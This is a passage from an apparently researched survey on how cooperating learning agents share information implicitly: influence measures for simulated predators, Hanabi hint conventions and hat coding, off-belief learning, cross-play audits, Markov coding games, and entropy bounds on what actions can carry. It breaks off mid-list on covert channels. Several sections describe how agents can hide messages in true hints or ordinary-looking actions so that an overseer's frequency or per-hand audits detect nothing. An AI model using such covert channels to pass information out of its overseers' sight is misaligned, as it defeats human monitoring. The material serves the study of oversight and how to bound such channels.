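To detect influence, Barton and colleagues borrowed convergent cross mapping from ecology. The method assumes that if X influences Y, Y's behaviour retains traces of X, just as the rocking of a moored boat can show when ships went past. To estimate what X was doing at a given moment, it finds other moments when a short run of Y's recent values was similar and looks up what X did then. If the estimates are good, and improve as more of the record is used, the researchers conclude that X influenced Y.

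Two predators that follow the same prey could seem to influence each other because both respond to its movements. To rule this out, Barton and colleagues made one predator stop hunting during the tests and move like a double pendulum, so that its path no longer depended on the prey. This predator could still have influenced the others indirectly, if the prey dodged it and the others followed the prey. But the chasers would have shown any such effect, and for them the measure was indistinguishable from zero.

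The learned team had the highest mean score, 13.70 on the paper's scale, compared with 4.29 for the spring team and 1.85 for the chasers. The pendulum predator clearly influenced the spring predators. Its influence on the learned predators was barely greater than on the chasers, and Barton and colleagues considered the difference too weak to support a conclusion. A team's score therefore does not show whether its hunters respond to one another.

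The learned predators' behaviour is harder to explain. They may have settled on fixed roles, as Grupen and colleagues' pursuers did when they could not see one another. Such roles can improve a team's results without the predators influencing one another during the chase, so convergent cross mapping would not detect them. The predators had also never trained with anything like a teammate that swings about and ignores the prey, so they may not have responded to it as they would to a normal partner. Jaques and colleagues add that the method becomes less reliable when behaviour is partly random. Each team also had only ten test episodes.

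In *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed building the measure into training, so that agents would learn to influence one another as well as to catch prey. They reported no experiment, and they expected that maximizing the measure would make the agents oscillate in response to one another and neglect the task. Training on the measure would also make it less useful to an overseer, because a high value would then show only that the training had worked.

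### Seven measures on a small grid

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) used seven measures in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate, and When Can a Tabular Study Tell?*, a manuscript under peer review, because any single measure can mislead. Two predators hunted two prey on grids of 5×5 and 8×8 squares, under three combinations of speed and with limited or unlimited stamina. A predator could capture prey alone. After 200,000 training games, the researchers switched learning off and compared the trained predators with random ones facing the same prey.

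| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the two predators have different nearest prey |
| Catching together | Share of captures with both predators within one step of the prey |
| Flanking | How often two predators near the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
| Move dependence | Mutual information between the predators' moves in the same situation, less a shuffled baseline |
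| Partner swap | Extra time to capture with a random partner or one from another training run |
| Pair beats its parts | Captures beyond what the two predators would add separately |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey keep |

Partner swap matters most where agents depend on private conventions, as some card-playing agents do. To illustrate "pair beats its parts", suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps. Replacing one of them with the first trained predator raises this to 5, and replacing it with the second raises it to 4. The trained predators add 3 and 2, so together they should make 7 captures if they hunt independently. If they make 9, the pair beats its parts by 2. Atif and colleagues counted a team as coordinated only if it passed this test and also flanked prey or caught them together more often than random predators did.

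Before calculating any of the measures on trained agents, the researchers wrote and timestamped twelve predictions and the rules for judging them. A script then applied the rules. The researchers left out one prediction, about the larger grid with a different amount of training. The results supported three of the other eleven, partly supported one, refuted five and failed to support two.

Their main prediction was that trained predators would coordinate little, however they learned. This was narrowly wrong, because the predators coordinated in two of the 24 combinations of learning methods and physical limits on the small grid. In both cases, the coordination disappeared when the agents always took their best moves instead of moving at random one time in ten. Trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations, but they flanked less often in 21,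 mostly because they came from the same side. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would behave this way, so the joint catches could be mistaken for teamwork.

The study also compared independent learners, which each keep a table of the value of their own moves, with a centralised learner, which keeps a single table covering every combination of the team's moves. Centralised predators coordinated no more than independent ones. On the small grid, the centralised predators caught prey together less often in all 12 comparisons, and they took up to 18 steps longer to capture prey.

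The centralised predators each chose a move by averaging over everything the partner might do. A variant in which both carried out the best joint move did better in one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where it cut the time to capture from 40.8 steps to 23.7. Even there, the predators caught prey together no more often than random predators did, so they did not meet the full definition of coordination. The variant did not help in any setting on the larger grid.

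On the small grid, the predators caught prey together least often when the prey were faster, although Atif and colleagues had expected more coordination in that setting. In Grupen and colleagues' game, the influence score rose as the pursuers got slower. These results do not contradict each other, because a slow pursuer in the game had little chance alone, whereas a predator on the grid could always capture prey without help.

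Atif and colleagues meant move dependence to identify coordination through moves, but they acknowledge that two predators facing the same situation can raise it without responding to each other. They still report the figures but no longer treat them as evidence of such coordination. Dropping that interpretation changed none of their verdicts.

On the larger grid, the way the software broke ties also affected the measure. The agents had tried so few moves there that their tables often rated several as equally good. Some versions of the program then took the first move on the list, a step to the right. In all 12 comparisons, predators that did this had higher move dependence than those that broke ties at random, but they never met the definition of coordination. The common cause was in the agents themselves, so observing the prey more closely would not have revealed it. Atif and colleagues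 note that exact ties are rare in neural networks. Still, copies of one learned policy could move alike because they share other habits.

### Evidence that pursuers inform one another

Lowe and colleagues' test for listening works for positions as well as messages. An investigator with the trained policies can take a recorded moment of a chase, change only where one pursuer sees its teammate, and check whether the pursuer chooses a different heading. If the policy is deterministic, any change in heading must come from the altered position. Greedy pursuers would not change heading. The test would detect even the pursuer that blindly copies a teammate, although its mutual information was zero with the prey's move held fixed.

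However, a pursuer might respond to a teammate's movement only to avoid a collision. To conclude that the teammate informed it, the investigator would also have to identify something that the movement revealed and the pursuer could not otherwise have known, such as an apple out of view or a gap that the teammate was about to close. Mutual information between the movement and that fact is a suitable measure, provided that it is conditioned on everything else the pursuer can see.

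The information should also help the team. Hiding the pursuers from one another after training can test this, but they may then fail only because the input is unfamiliar. Training another team whose members never see one another avoids this problem, but that team may find a substitute, such as fixed roles. If both teams catch less than the original team does when its members can see one another, there is a much stronger case that the original pursuers relied on one another's positions. The test of whether a pair beats its parts can add support, though it does not distinguish fixed roles from information passed during the hunt.

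It is fair to say that pursuers inform one another if a pursuer responds when the position it sees for a teammate is altered, that position reveals a fact, and the team makes fewer captures without access to that position. A measurement in bits can then indicate how much information they convey, once it excludes the effects of the prey and of chance. Someone who had only the tracks of an unknown swarm could not run any of the tests that alter what an agent sees.

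None of these experiments applied the full combination to one team. Grupen and colleagues' pursuers very probably used one another's positions, because an otherwise identical team whose members could not see one another failed at speeds where these pursuers succeeded. It is unknown how much of the 0.375 bits came from this and how much came from the evader they were all chasing.

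## Card-game agents whose hints carry a second meaning

The simulated pursuers mostly had no message channel for an overseer to read. Players of the card game Hanabi do have one, where every message is public and the rules allow only true ones. Learned players still use it to share information that no message states, because the choice of one true message over another can carry meaning.

### A game of true hints

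Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in order of rank and scores a point for each card, up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. A discard returns a token, and the team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order.

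A log of hints is easy to read. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which tests language models as Hanabi players, includes a game record in which one player points out player 1's yellow cards and the next points out player 1's 2s. Together, the hints identify a yellow 2, which player 1 can play because the yellow stack has reached 1.

Partners can also agree on a less obvious meaning for a hint. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left". The cards pointed out really are blue, so the hint is still true. A hint can also inform a player who did not receive it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses the finesse, a standard tactic in which player A tells player C about a 2 and player B concludes that B holds a 1. B can work this out only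 by knowing A's strategy.

### The Implicit Channel Protocol

Wang, Chen and colleagues trained agents to use their choice of hint as a code (*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, 2024). Their Implicit Channel Protocol relies on "scouting actions", which mainly affect what agents observe and either leave the rest of the game unchanged or always change it in the same way. Hanabi hints qualify because each uses up one token, whatever it reveals.

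On each turn, an agent's policy either chooses an ordinary action or decides to send information. If it decides to send, a second policy picks a numbered message m, and a map P converts m into a scouting action, P(m). Every agent sees the action and has the same map, so each can reverse the map to recover m.

The researchers built in much of this by deciding which actions count as scouting actions and giving the agents a shared map they could decode. The agents learned when to send a message, which one to send in each situation, and how to respond to one. Their task was therefore much easier than that of Bernard and colleagues' simulated foragers, which had to learn that a delay could carry information.

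Wang and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. With a random map, the program paired each message number with a scouting action before training, and the agents learned to use the numbers. With a delayed map, the agents first learned to communicate over an ordinary message channel. The researchers then removed the channel, assigned its messages to scouting actions, and trained the agents further in the real game.

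They tested the random map in two tasks they designed. In Guessing Numbers, each of three agents has a digit that only the other two can see. A hint reveals whether one segment of a teammate's digit is lit on a seven-segment display. Agents using the protocol needed 8.63 steps on average for everyone to guess, compared with about 12.4 for agents that learned without it. The content of a hint, "on" or "off", carries at most 1 bit. But the sender chooses from 14 hints, seven for each teammate, so the choice alone could identify any of the ten digits.

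In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a grid of 25 squares looking for targets that only their teammates can see. They can also reveal a neighbouring square. Agents using the protocol scored 2.17 times as much as those without it.

### One number for three players

For Hanabi, the best version of the protocol used an arithmetic trick from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats. Suppose a player is about to give a hint to three teammates. Eight codes stand for useful moves, with 0 to 3 for playing one of four cards and 4 to 7 for discarding one. A shared rule assigns each teammate a code based on that teammate's cards. If the codes are 2, 5 and 4, the player adds them to get 11, divides by 8, and gives a hint that stands for the remainder, 3.

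The first receiver sees the other two hands, so it knows their codes are 5 and 4. It subtracts both from 3 to get −6, then adds 8 to get 2. The second receiver does the same with 2 and 4 to get 5, and the third does it with 2 and 5 to get 4. A single choice among eight hints carries 3 bits, but it gives each of the three players a 3-bit instruction because each already knew two of the three numbers.

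The trick also defeats an audit that compares hints with one hand at a time. If the codes are independent and all eight are equally common, the announced number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7 whatever the first receiver's code is, so the mutual information between the hint and that code is zero. It is 3 bits when the other two codes are held fixed.

Programmers used hat coding in Hanabi before agents learned to. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes HatBot, a hand-written program that uses the choice of teammate and the choice of colour or rank to encode the sum. With five players, there are eight combinations (four teammates times two kinds of hint), and smaller teams have fewer. According to *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019), a 2017 program extended hat coding to other team sizes. To do so, it had to drop the rule that a hint must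 point out at least one card, because the code could otherwise require a hint that the rules did not allow.

In four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 91 per cent of games. The best earlier learning method the paper cites, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averaged 23.81 and got a perfect score in 41.45 per cent. A hand-written hat-coding program that also searches ahead during play did slightly better than both, at 24.96.

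The comparison with SAD is less reliable than it looks. The 24.91 comes from the best of more than three training runs, and ordinary learners have also improved. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) raised a standard method's average in three-player games from 23.71 to 24.32 with a faster training system. The rules may have differed too. Wang and colleagues describe five-card hands, but in four-player games each player normally gets four cards (*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, 2022). One of their comparison programs also played without the usual restrictions on hints. If their own agents did too, those agents had more hints available for the code.

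The literal content of the hints still had some value. When the researchers shuffled which hint stood for which message and retrained only the agents' other actions, the scores changed, and some shuffled assignments scored higher than the original. The agents were probably getting information both from the cards a hint pointed out and from the message it stood for.

### Bids that partners learn to interpret

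In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of agents to bid in contract bridge without giving them a map from bids to meanings. Two partners each hold 13 cards and take turns proposing how many tricks they can win and with which suit as trumps. Each proposal must be higher than the last, and the final one commits the partnership. In this simplified version, the opponents always passed.

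Training alternated between two networks. A belief network learned to predict a partner's cards from its bids. A policy network then learned to bid, using its own cards and those predictions. Besides the score, it earned a bonus for bids that improved its partner's predictions:

r = KL(x‖b*) − KL(x‖b′),

where x is the bidder's actual hand, b* is the partner's best prediction so far, b′ is the prediction after the new bid, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the partner gave a one-in-four chance to a card that the bidder holds, and the bid raises this to one in two, that card adds 1 bit to the bonus. Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus paid for any change in another agent's behaviour, but this one pays only for making a partner's beliefs more accurate.

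Tian and colleagues then compared the hands agents held when they made a bid with the hands their partners inferred from it, using the players' usual count of 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. Agents that opened with one spade held an average of 4.5 points in spades, and their partners predicted 4.6. Agents that opened with a pass held 5.4 points across all suits, and their partners predicted 5.3. Some high bids were harder to interpret. Agents that opened with four clubs held 5.3 points in diamonds, but their partners predicted 4.0.

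Partners also acted on these inferences. In one sample deal, after its partner had bid hearts twice, an agent with only two hearts bid to win twelve tricks with hearts as trumps. Agents trained without the bonus still learned to bid, but they improved more slowly later in training.

Bridge players could guess much of this code, since a spade bid usually meant strength in spades. This is partly because each agent, before learning to communicate, learned which contracts would score well given its own hand. Its bids therefore already indicated its strong suits, and the bonus could build on that. A randomly assigned map has no such starting point, so an outsider has fewer clues to the resulting code.

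In a second task, an agent called Guide knew which of three landmarks its partner, Listener, had to reach, but could communicate only by moving. With the bonus, Guide went to the landmark and Listener followed. Without the bonus, Listener ignored Guide and settled in the middle of the three landmarks. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had learned to lead a partner to a landmark from the shared reward alone, so agents can learn this behaviour without a bonus, but they don't do so reliably.

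### Cross-play

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test for private conventions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD to play two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another.

In one failed pair, the sender used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the receiver took it to mean "play your second". Both conventions had worked well in the runs that produced them.

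The paper's method, Other-Play, discourages such conventions by relabelling the colours at random for each agent in every training game. One agent may see a card as blue while its partner sees it as red. A convention that gives blue a special meaning then fails during training, so the agents do not learn it. Relabelling raised SAD's cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted which of their cards they could play raised the average further, to 22.07.

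Some private conventions survived relabelling the colours because they did not depend on a particular colour. One agent, for example, used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-trained agent. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one. Pairs lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent of games with the ordinary one.

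### Training agents to take hints literally

Off-belief learning is designed to prevent private conventions of every kind. During training, an agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them, but it expects everyone to follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. In the basic version, π₀ acts at random.

To see what this does, suppose that a player learns that one of its cards is green, and that half of all green cards would be playable at that moment. A partner that hints only at playable cards has effectively told the player to go ahead. A random partner would have been just as likely to give the hint either way, so the chance remains one half. In general, the probability of a hand x after a hint a is proportional to

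P(x) · P(content of a | x) · π₀(a | x).

If π₀ chooses its actions without regard to the hidden cards, the last term is the same for every hand that fits the hint and cancels out. The player then learns only what the hint literally reveals, which Hu and colleagues (2021) call grounded information.

Training with a partner that really acted at random would not work as well, because an agent would have no reason to give helpful hints to someone who will ignore them. Off-belief learning avoids this by having agents assume that future play will be sensible. In a small game that shows the difference, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or quit for 1 point.

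Ordinary agents learned to use the light. They scored 10 with their own partners, but about half the runs had settled on the opposite code, and agents with opposite codes lost 10 when paired. Agents trained to respond to a random partner quit. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with any partner from the ten runs.

Off-belief learning can also be applied in levels. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. This brings conventions back, but in a predictable way. Level 1 agents hint at colour first in some situations and rank first in others, so level 2 agents learn to treat the order as evidence. They interpret it in nearly the same way across runs because every run starts from the same level 1 behaviour.

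The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. "Human imitator" is a program trained on 240,954 games between people. The SAD agents come from the earlier study and use a different network design.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
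| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents' scores barely dropped when they played with unfamiliar partners, but they were about 3 points lower than Other-Play agents' scores with copies of themselves. Level 1 agents used many hints because each one conveyed only its literal content. When hint tokens ran low, they sometimes risked a life by playing an unknown card. By level 4 that gap had almost disappeared, though the agents were again inferring more from a hint than it literally revealed.

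The method also takes more computing power, because each level needs its own model of what the hidden cards are likely to be, and running that model took one or two graphics processors on top of the usual three. The guarantee that separate runs will reach the same policy applies only when agents take turns. If agents move simultaneously, as Grupen and colleagues' pursuers do, designers would have to impose an order on the moves during training, and that order could affect the result.

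Hu and colleagues note that giving agents the literal facts as an input would not stop them from developing conventions, because training could attach new meanings to those facts.

### Auditing a log of true hints

Hanabi players using hat coding can communicate through hints that are all literally true, but an overseer can still tell from the game log that a code exists. Hu and colleagues sorted the cards that agents played by what the player knew about them from hints and card counting. Level 1 off-belief agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. SAD agents often played cards without knowing either, yet scored almost 24 with their usual partners. Luck could hardly explain that score, so they must have been getting information from something other than the hints' literal content. This check requires the deck order and the moves as well as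 the hints, but no access to the policies.

An overseer with access to the policies can pair agents from separate training runs, as in cross-play. A large drop in score suggests that the agents rely on private conventions, though unfamiliar situations can also lower the score. To look for the conventions themselves, Hu and colleagues (2020) tabulated how often each move followed each hint over 1,000 games. If one agent usually plays its second card after a hint that another agent uses to request a discard, their conflicting conventions are fairly clearly contributing to the drop. But such a table covers one hint and one response at a time, so it could miss hat coding, where the right response depends on everyone's cards.

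Lowe and colleagues' test for listening is more direct. If replacing a hint to one player with a different true hint changes another player's move, that second player is responding to more than the colours and ranks of its own cards. This shows that the second player is listening, but not that the hint has a private meaning, because the player may be drawing an inference that any good player would draw.

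Wang and colleagues did not pair agents from separate runs. Agents with different random maps would probably misread one another badly, because their training does not prepare them for another map.

A good cross-play score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because separate runs can reach the same convention. In the 2021 experiments, Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another but only 4.05 with an agent that communicated mainly through colour. Nearly all the Other-Play agents had learned to use rank hints to mean "play this card", so they understood one another but were not easy for others to understand. Similarly, the ordinary agent in the board game club averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of training, but 9.15 with people.

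Agents can also agree on a code after they meet. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained a teacher and a student to do this. Both first saw the same series of numbers while the teacher sent a symbol for each. The teacher then saw a number hidden from the student and sent a symbol, and the student had to identify the number. One version of training scrambled the symbols differently in every game, so no fixed code could work. This improved the agents' results with partners they had never met. Such agents could do well in cross-play while using a code that the overseer did not know, although the overseer could see from a log of the opening exchange how they had set it up.

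None of these experiments rewarded agents for hiding their meaning from an overseer. For conventions that form without such a reward, cross-play is most useful when the partners come from different training methods as well as different runs. An overseer with only one finished team would first have to train those partners or get them from someone else.

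## How much information a policy's actions can carry

A Hanabi player can choose a hint for its second meaning and lose only some of the literal content. In most other tasks, signaling through actions interferes more with the task itself. A drone that turns east to inform a teammate also ends up further east, which may be the wrong place for the search. This tradeoff limits how much information a team's actions can convey. An overseer who knows the limit can put an upper bound on how much information passes between agents this way, without finding or deciphering their signaling code.

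### A control task with a message attached

Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, studied this cost with a two-player game that they call a Markov coding game. The sender receives a random message from a list that both players know. It then performs a control task unrelated to the message, such as balancing a pole. The task is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state and the sender's action determine how likely each next state is. The receiver sees only the trajectory, the full record of states and actions, and guesses the message. Both players earn

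R + ζ · (1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong),

where R is the total reward from the control task and ζ, the Greek letter zeta, is the value of a correct guess.

The simplest example in the paper lasts one step. There are two equally likely messages, and the sender has three actions, with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The pair receives an additional reward of ζ if the receiver identifies the message correctly. If the sender ignores the message and always takes the 4-point action, the receiver can only guess at random, and the average total reward is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, the receiver is always right, and the average is 3.5 + ζ. Signalling therefore gives a higher average reward when ζ exceeds 1. When ζ is 10, for example, the average is 13.5 with signalling and 9 without it.

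Two agents that learn separately can still fail to communicate. The sender may learn early on that the 4-point action gives the highest reward and take it every time. The receiver then has no reason to look at the action, since it never varies. If the sender tries the 3-point action for one of the messages, it loses a point and the receiver's guess stays the same, so training discourages the attempt. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The speaker and listener that Eccles and colleagues trained on handwritten digits got stuck in a similar way, even though sending messages did not reduce their reward.

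Sokota and colleagues say the difficulty arises because reinforcement learning usually values an action by the rewards that follow it. The 3-point action's value as a signal also depends on what the sender would have done with the other message, which can't be seen in any single episode. A team may therefore not signal even where signalling would earn a high reward.

### Why randomness leaves room for a message

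An observer learns nothing from an action it could have predicted, so a policy can convey a message only if it sometimes takes different actions in the same state. Suppose a delivery robot passes each pillar on the left or right at random, with equal probability, and neither side is quicker. If the robot instead uses its choice of side to signal a yes or no, each equally likely, it still goes left half the time and arrives no later. But an observer who knows which side means yes learns 1 bit at every pillar.

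Sokota and colleagues built their senders on this principle. They trained a policy with a bonus for varied actions on top of the task's reward, then used the message to determine choices that the policy would have made at random. Averaged over all messages, such a sender takes each action exactly as often as the original policy does, so its expected return (total reward) is the same. A monitor that checks only these overall frequencies will find nothing wrong. For any one message, however, the frequencies generally differ from the policy's, so an overseer who can rerun the sender many times with the same message could detect the difference.

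In a small test on a grid of 16 squares, the sender had eight steps to reach the opposite corner and earned 1 point if it arrived in time. Only 20 routes take the minimum of six steps, so with 32 messages some must use longer routes, which earn the same point if the sender meets the deadline. For comparison, the researchers trained a second sender by ordinary reinforcement learning and paired it with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. Both senders did well with 8 and 32 messages. With 128, the second sender got its message across only slightly more than half the time, while the first stayed at or near the optimum.

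Larger tests used Cartpole, in which the sender balances a pole on a moving cart, and the video game Pong. The sender chose between two actions, left and right in Cartpole and up and down in Pong. The message was a black-and-white image, with every possible image equally likely. Images were 16 by 16 pixels (256 bits) in Cartpole and 22 by 22 (484 bits) in Pong. A choice between two actions carries at most 1 bit, so the senders needed at least 256 and 484 moves. With suitable amounts of randomness, they transmitted the images perfectly and still earned the maximum return, on average over ten runs. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, repeated the tests with short texts as messages. They started from policies that had scored perfectly in 100 out of 100 games, and the expected scores remained perfect.

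In the 2022 experiments, the game also sometimes replaced the sender's chosen action with a random one. In Cartpole, the senders kept the maximum return while errors accumulated in the image, though the errors were hard to see when 5 per cent of actions were random. In Pong, at the same rate, the image arrived intact but the sender won only about 80 per cent of its games. When half of all actions were random, the senders played badly and the images were unclear.

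The researchers gave the senders and receivers in these experiments the policy and a shared procedure for relating messages to actions, much as Wang and colleagues gave their Hanabi agents a map from messages to hints. Because the agents did not invent their own codes, the results show how much information a policy's actions *can* carry. The ordinary learner had trouble with 128 messages, which suggests that agents left to find a code by trial and error would often use much less of that capacity.

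### When the receiver sees only the outcome

Agents often cannot see what a teammate does, only what happens next. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, therefore treat the environment itself as a communication channel. The sender's action X goes in and the next state S⁺ comes out, and the receiver sees only the states. They call this the action-state channel. Its capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass reliably, is

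C = max I(X; S⁺ | S),

where S is the current state and the maximum is over all the policies the sender could follow. The sender can choose its actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state and still reach this rate, at least in theory and for very long messages.

Lucky Wheel, one of the test environments, is simple enough to work out by hand. A wheel has three regions, which are worth 5, 0 and −5 points. At each step, the sender turns it clockwise or anticlockwise. Four times in five, the pointer moves to the next region, and otherwise it stays where it is. A sender that chooses each direction half the time produces 1 bit per step. The receiver learns the direction only when the pointer moves, so an average of 0.8 bits per step gets through.

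A sender that must also earn some minimum average reward V may have to send information at a lower rate. To find the highest possible rate for each V, Wu and colleagues optimise the share of time the sender spends on each action in each state. The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares and the information rate is a concave function of them, so this is a convex optimisation problem, in which any local maximum is also a global maximum. A computer can therefore solve it reliably if the environment's transition probabilities are known and the number of states is manageable.

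The curve of capacity against reward is also concave, so giving up a little reward near the maximum adds more information than giving up the same amount when the reward is lower. An example is the one-step game repeated many times, where the receiver sees every action and the sender uses only the 4-point and 3-point actions.

| How often the sender takes the 3-point action | Average reward | Most information per choice |
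|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.0 | 0 bits |
| 1 time in 10 | 3.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 time in 5 | 3.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 1 time in 2 | 3.5 | 1 bit |

Giving up the first tenth of a point of performance lets a policy's actions carry 0.47 bits, and giving up the next tenth adds only 0.25. An overseer who accepts even a slight shortfall therefore leaves room for a fair amount of communication, and good results are weak evidence that none is taking place.

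Because the capacity applies to very long messages, Wu and colleagues also trained neural networks to encode and decode short ones. In Catch the Ball, the sender moves a board along the bottom of a small grid to catch falling balls. With reliable controls, it conveyed one bit every five steps without error, while its average reward fell about 10 per cent, from 1.66 to 1.5. Allowing the receiver to get one bit in 10,000 wrong raised the reward to 1.6. Communicating at the same rate reduced the reward much more in Erratic Robot, where a robot collects goods on a grid and sometimes takes an extra step by accident. There the reward fell 40 per cent, from 0.753 to 0.45.

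How much information the actions can carry also depends on how random the policy was to begin with. When the researchers trained a sender on Lucky Wheel to match the best deterministic policy, the receiver got half the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing. When the sender instead matched a policy that turned the wheel one way 70 per cent of the time and the other way 30 per cent, it could convey one bit every five steps. About 0.3 per cent of bits were wrong, and the sender earned almost as much reward as that policy normally does. By the same arithmetic as before, this policy's actions could carry at most about 0.7 bits per step, 3.5 times the rate at which the networks communicated.

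### What an auditor can bound

Suppose an overseer knows a policy and can check that an agent takes each action in each state as often as the policy prescribes. If M is whatever the agent might be trying to tell someone, A is its action and S is the state, then

I(M; A | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, M) ≤ H(A | S),

because the entropy subtracted in the middle is never negative. An action cannot carry more information than its own unpredictability. The bound applies to every possible code, so the overseer doesn't need to know which one the agents use, or whether they use one at all. For a whole run, the ceiling is the sum over its steps. If an agent takes its usual action nine times in ten and one particular alternative otherwise, 100 steps can carry at most 47 bits.

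The message also limits how much an agent's actions can carry, because an agent cannot convey more than it knows. Sokota and colleagues note that the limit is the smaller of two entropies, the message's and the action's. A drone that knows only whether the missing walker is in the east or the west of the moor can convey at most 1 bit, however much it varies its flight.

When calculating the entropy of an action given the state S, S has to be what the *receiver* knows. In a Markov coding game, the receiver sees every state, so only the message is hidden from it. But team members usually have observations of their own. Suppose a drone has a deterministic policy that always turns it towards anything warm. Given its camera image, the turn has no entropy, but a teammate who cannot see the image learns from the turn where the warm spot is. An overseer who calculated the entropy from the drone's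 own observations would conclude that the drone could tell nobody anything, although it gives the teammate 1 bit just by following its policy.

The action A must include everything the sender does that the receiver can perceive. A drone's choice among four headings can carry at most 2 bits, but the drone may also vary its speed or when it turns, and the 2-bit limit doesn't count information carried in those ways.

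Checking that the agent follows its policy can also be difficult. In a large environment, an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so counting how often it takes each action in a given state won't work. An overseer with access to the policy can read off the probability of each action, but has to trust that this policy controls the agent. Someone who has only a record of the agent's behavior would have to estimate the probabilities from similar states, and could mistake predictable responses to small differences between those states for randomness.

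A high upper bound is not evidence of communication. An agent that moves completely at random has the highest possible bound but conveys nothing. The bound is most useful when it is low, because it can then rule out any coordination that needs more information than the bound allows.

### The cost of a lower ceiling

An overseer who thinks a policy's actions could carry too much information can make the policy less random. This need not lower the average reward in tasks of the kind that Wu and colleagues study, where one agent sees the whole state, because at least one deterministic policy achieves the highest average reward. On the grid of 16 squares, the overseer could prescribe one of the 20 shortest routes. Any departure from that route would then be obvious, because the overseer would no longer have to accept many different routes as normal.

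However, agents that are still learning need randomness to try out new actions, and agents with an opponent may need it to avoid being predictable. If search drones always fly the same pattern, someone who wants to evade them can learn it. An agent with a deterministic policy can also still reveal its private observations. For example, the drone that turns towards warmth reveals that it has sensed some.

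Adding noise to the controls is less promising, because in these games it would ruin the task well before it stopped the sender from passing information. At 5 per cent random actions, the images came through almost undamaged in both games, although the Pong sender was already losing more often. If a random action is equally likely to be either of two moves, it matches the sender's choice half the time. A choice between two moves can therefore still carry up to 0.83 bits with 5 per cent random actions. With 50 per cent, when the senders could no longer play properly, it can carry up to 0.19 bits.

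Restricting what the receiver can see does not affect how well the sender can do its own task. Suppose the receiver in the one-step game cannot tell the 4-point action from the 3-point action. To signal, the sender must now use the 0-point action for one of the messages, so the pair scores 2 + ζ. This beats silence only if ζ exceeds 4, up from 1 before the restriction. An overseer could try something similar with a team by giving each agent only the rough positions of the others, which would hide small movements.

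Coarser observations of teammates also make legitimate coordination harder. Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, for example, could not catch a much faster evader without seeing one another. The task determines how coarse the observations can be. Drones that only have to avoid collisions may need precise positions for neighbours within a few metres but no information about drones farther away.

### Bandwidth limits in computer security

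Computer security researchers have faced the same trade-off since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it leaking the data to its owner. The program could hide information in the bill for its services, or signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer. Lampson calls the second route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to transfer information. Today it would be called a covert timing channel. He notes that such a channel is noisy, but that a suitable code can still send information through it reliably, provided the program's effect on the computer's load is not zero.

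Lampson's remedy, which he calls masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. The operating system then has to enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson expected that this might take a lot of resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead, which would take fewer. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels would degrade performance unreasonably.

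The US Department of Defense (1985) attached numbers to the idea in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle classified information. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds for a channel's maximum rate:

- Above 100 bits per second, the rate counts as high, and it is inappropriate to call the system secure.
- Below 1 bit per second, the channel is acceptable in most settings.
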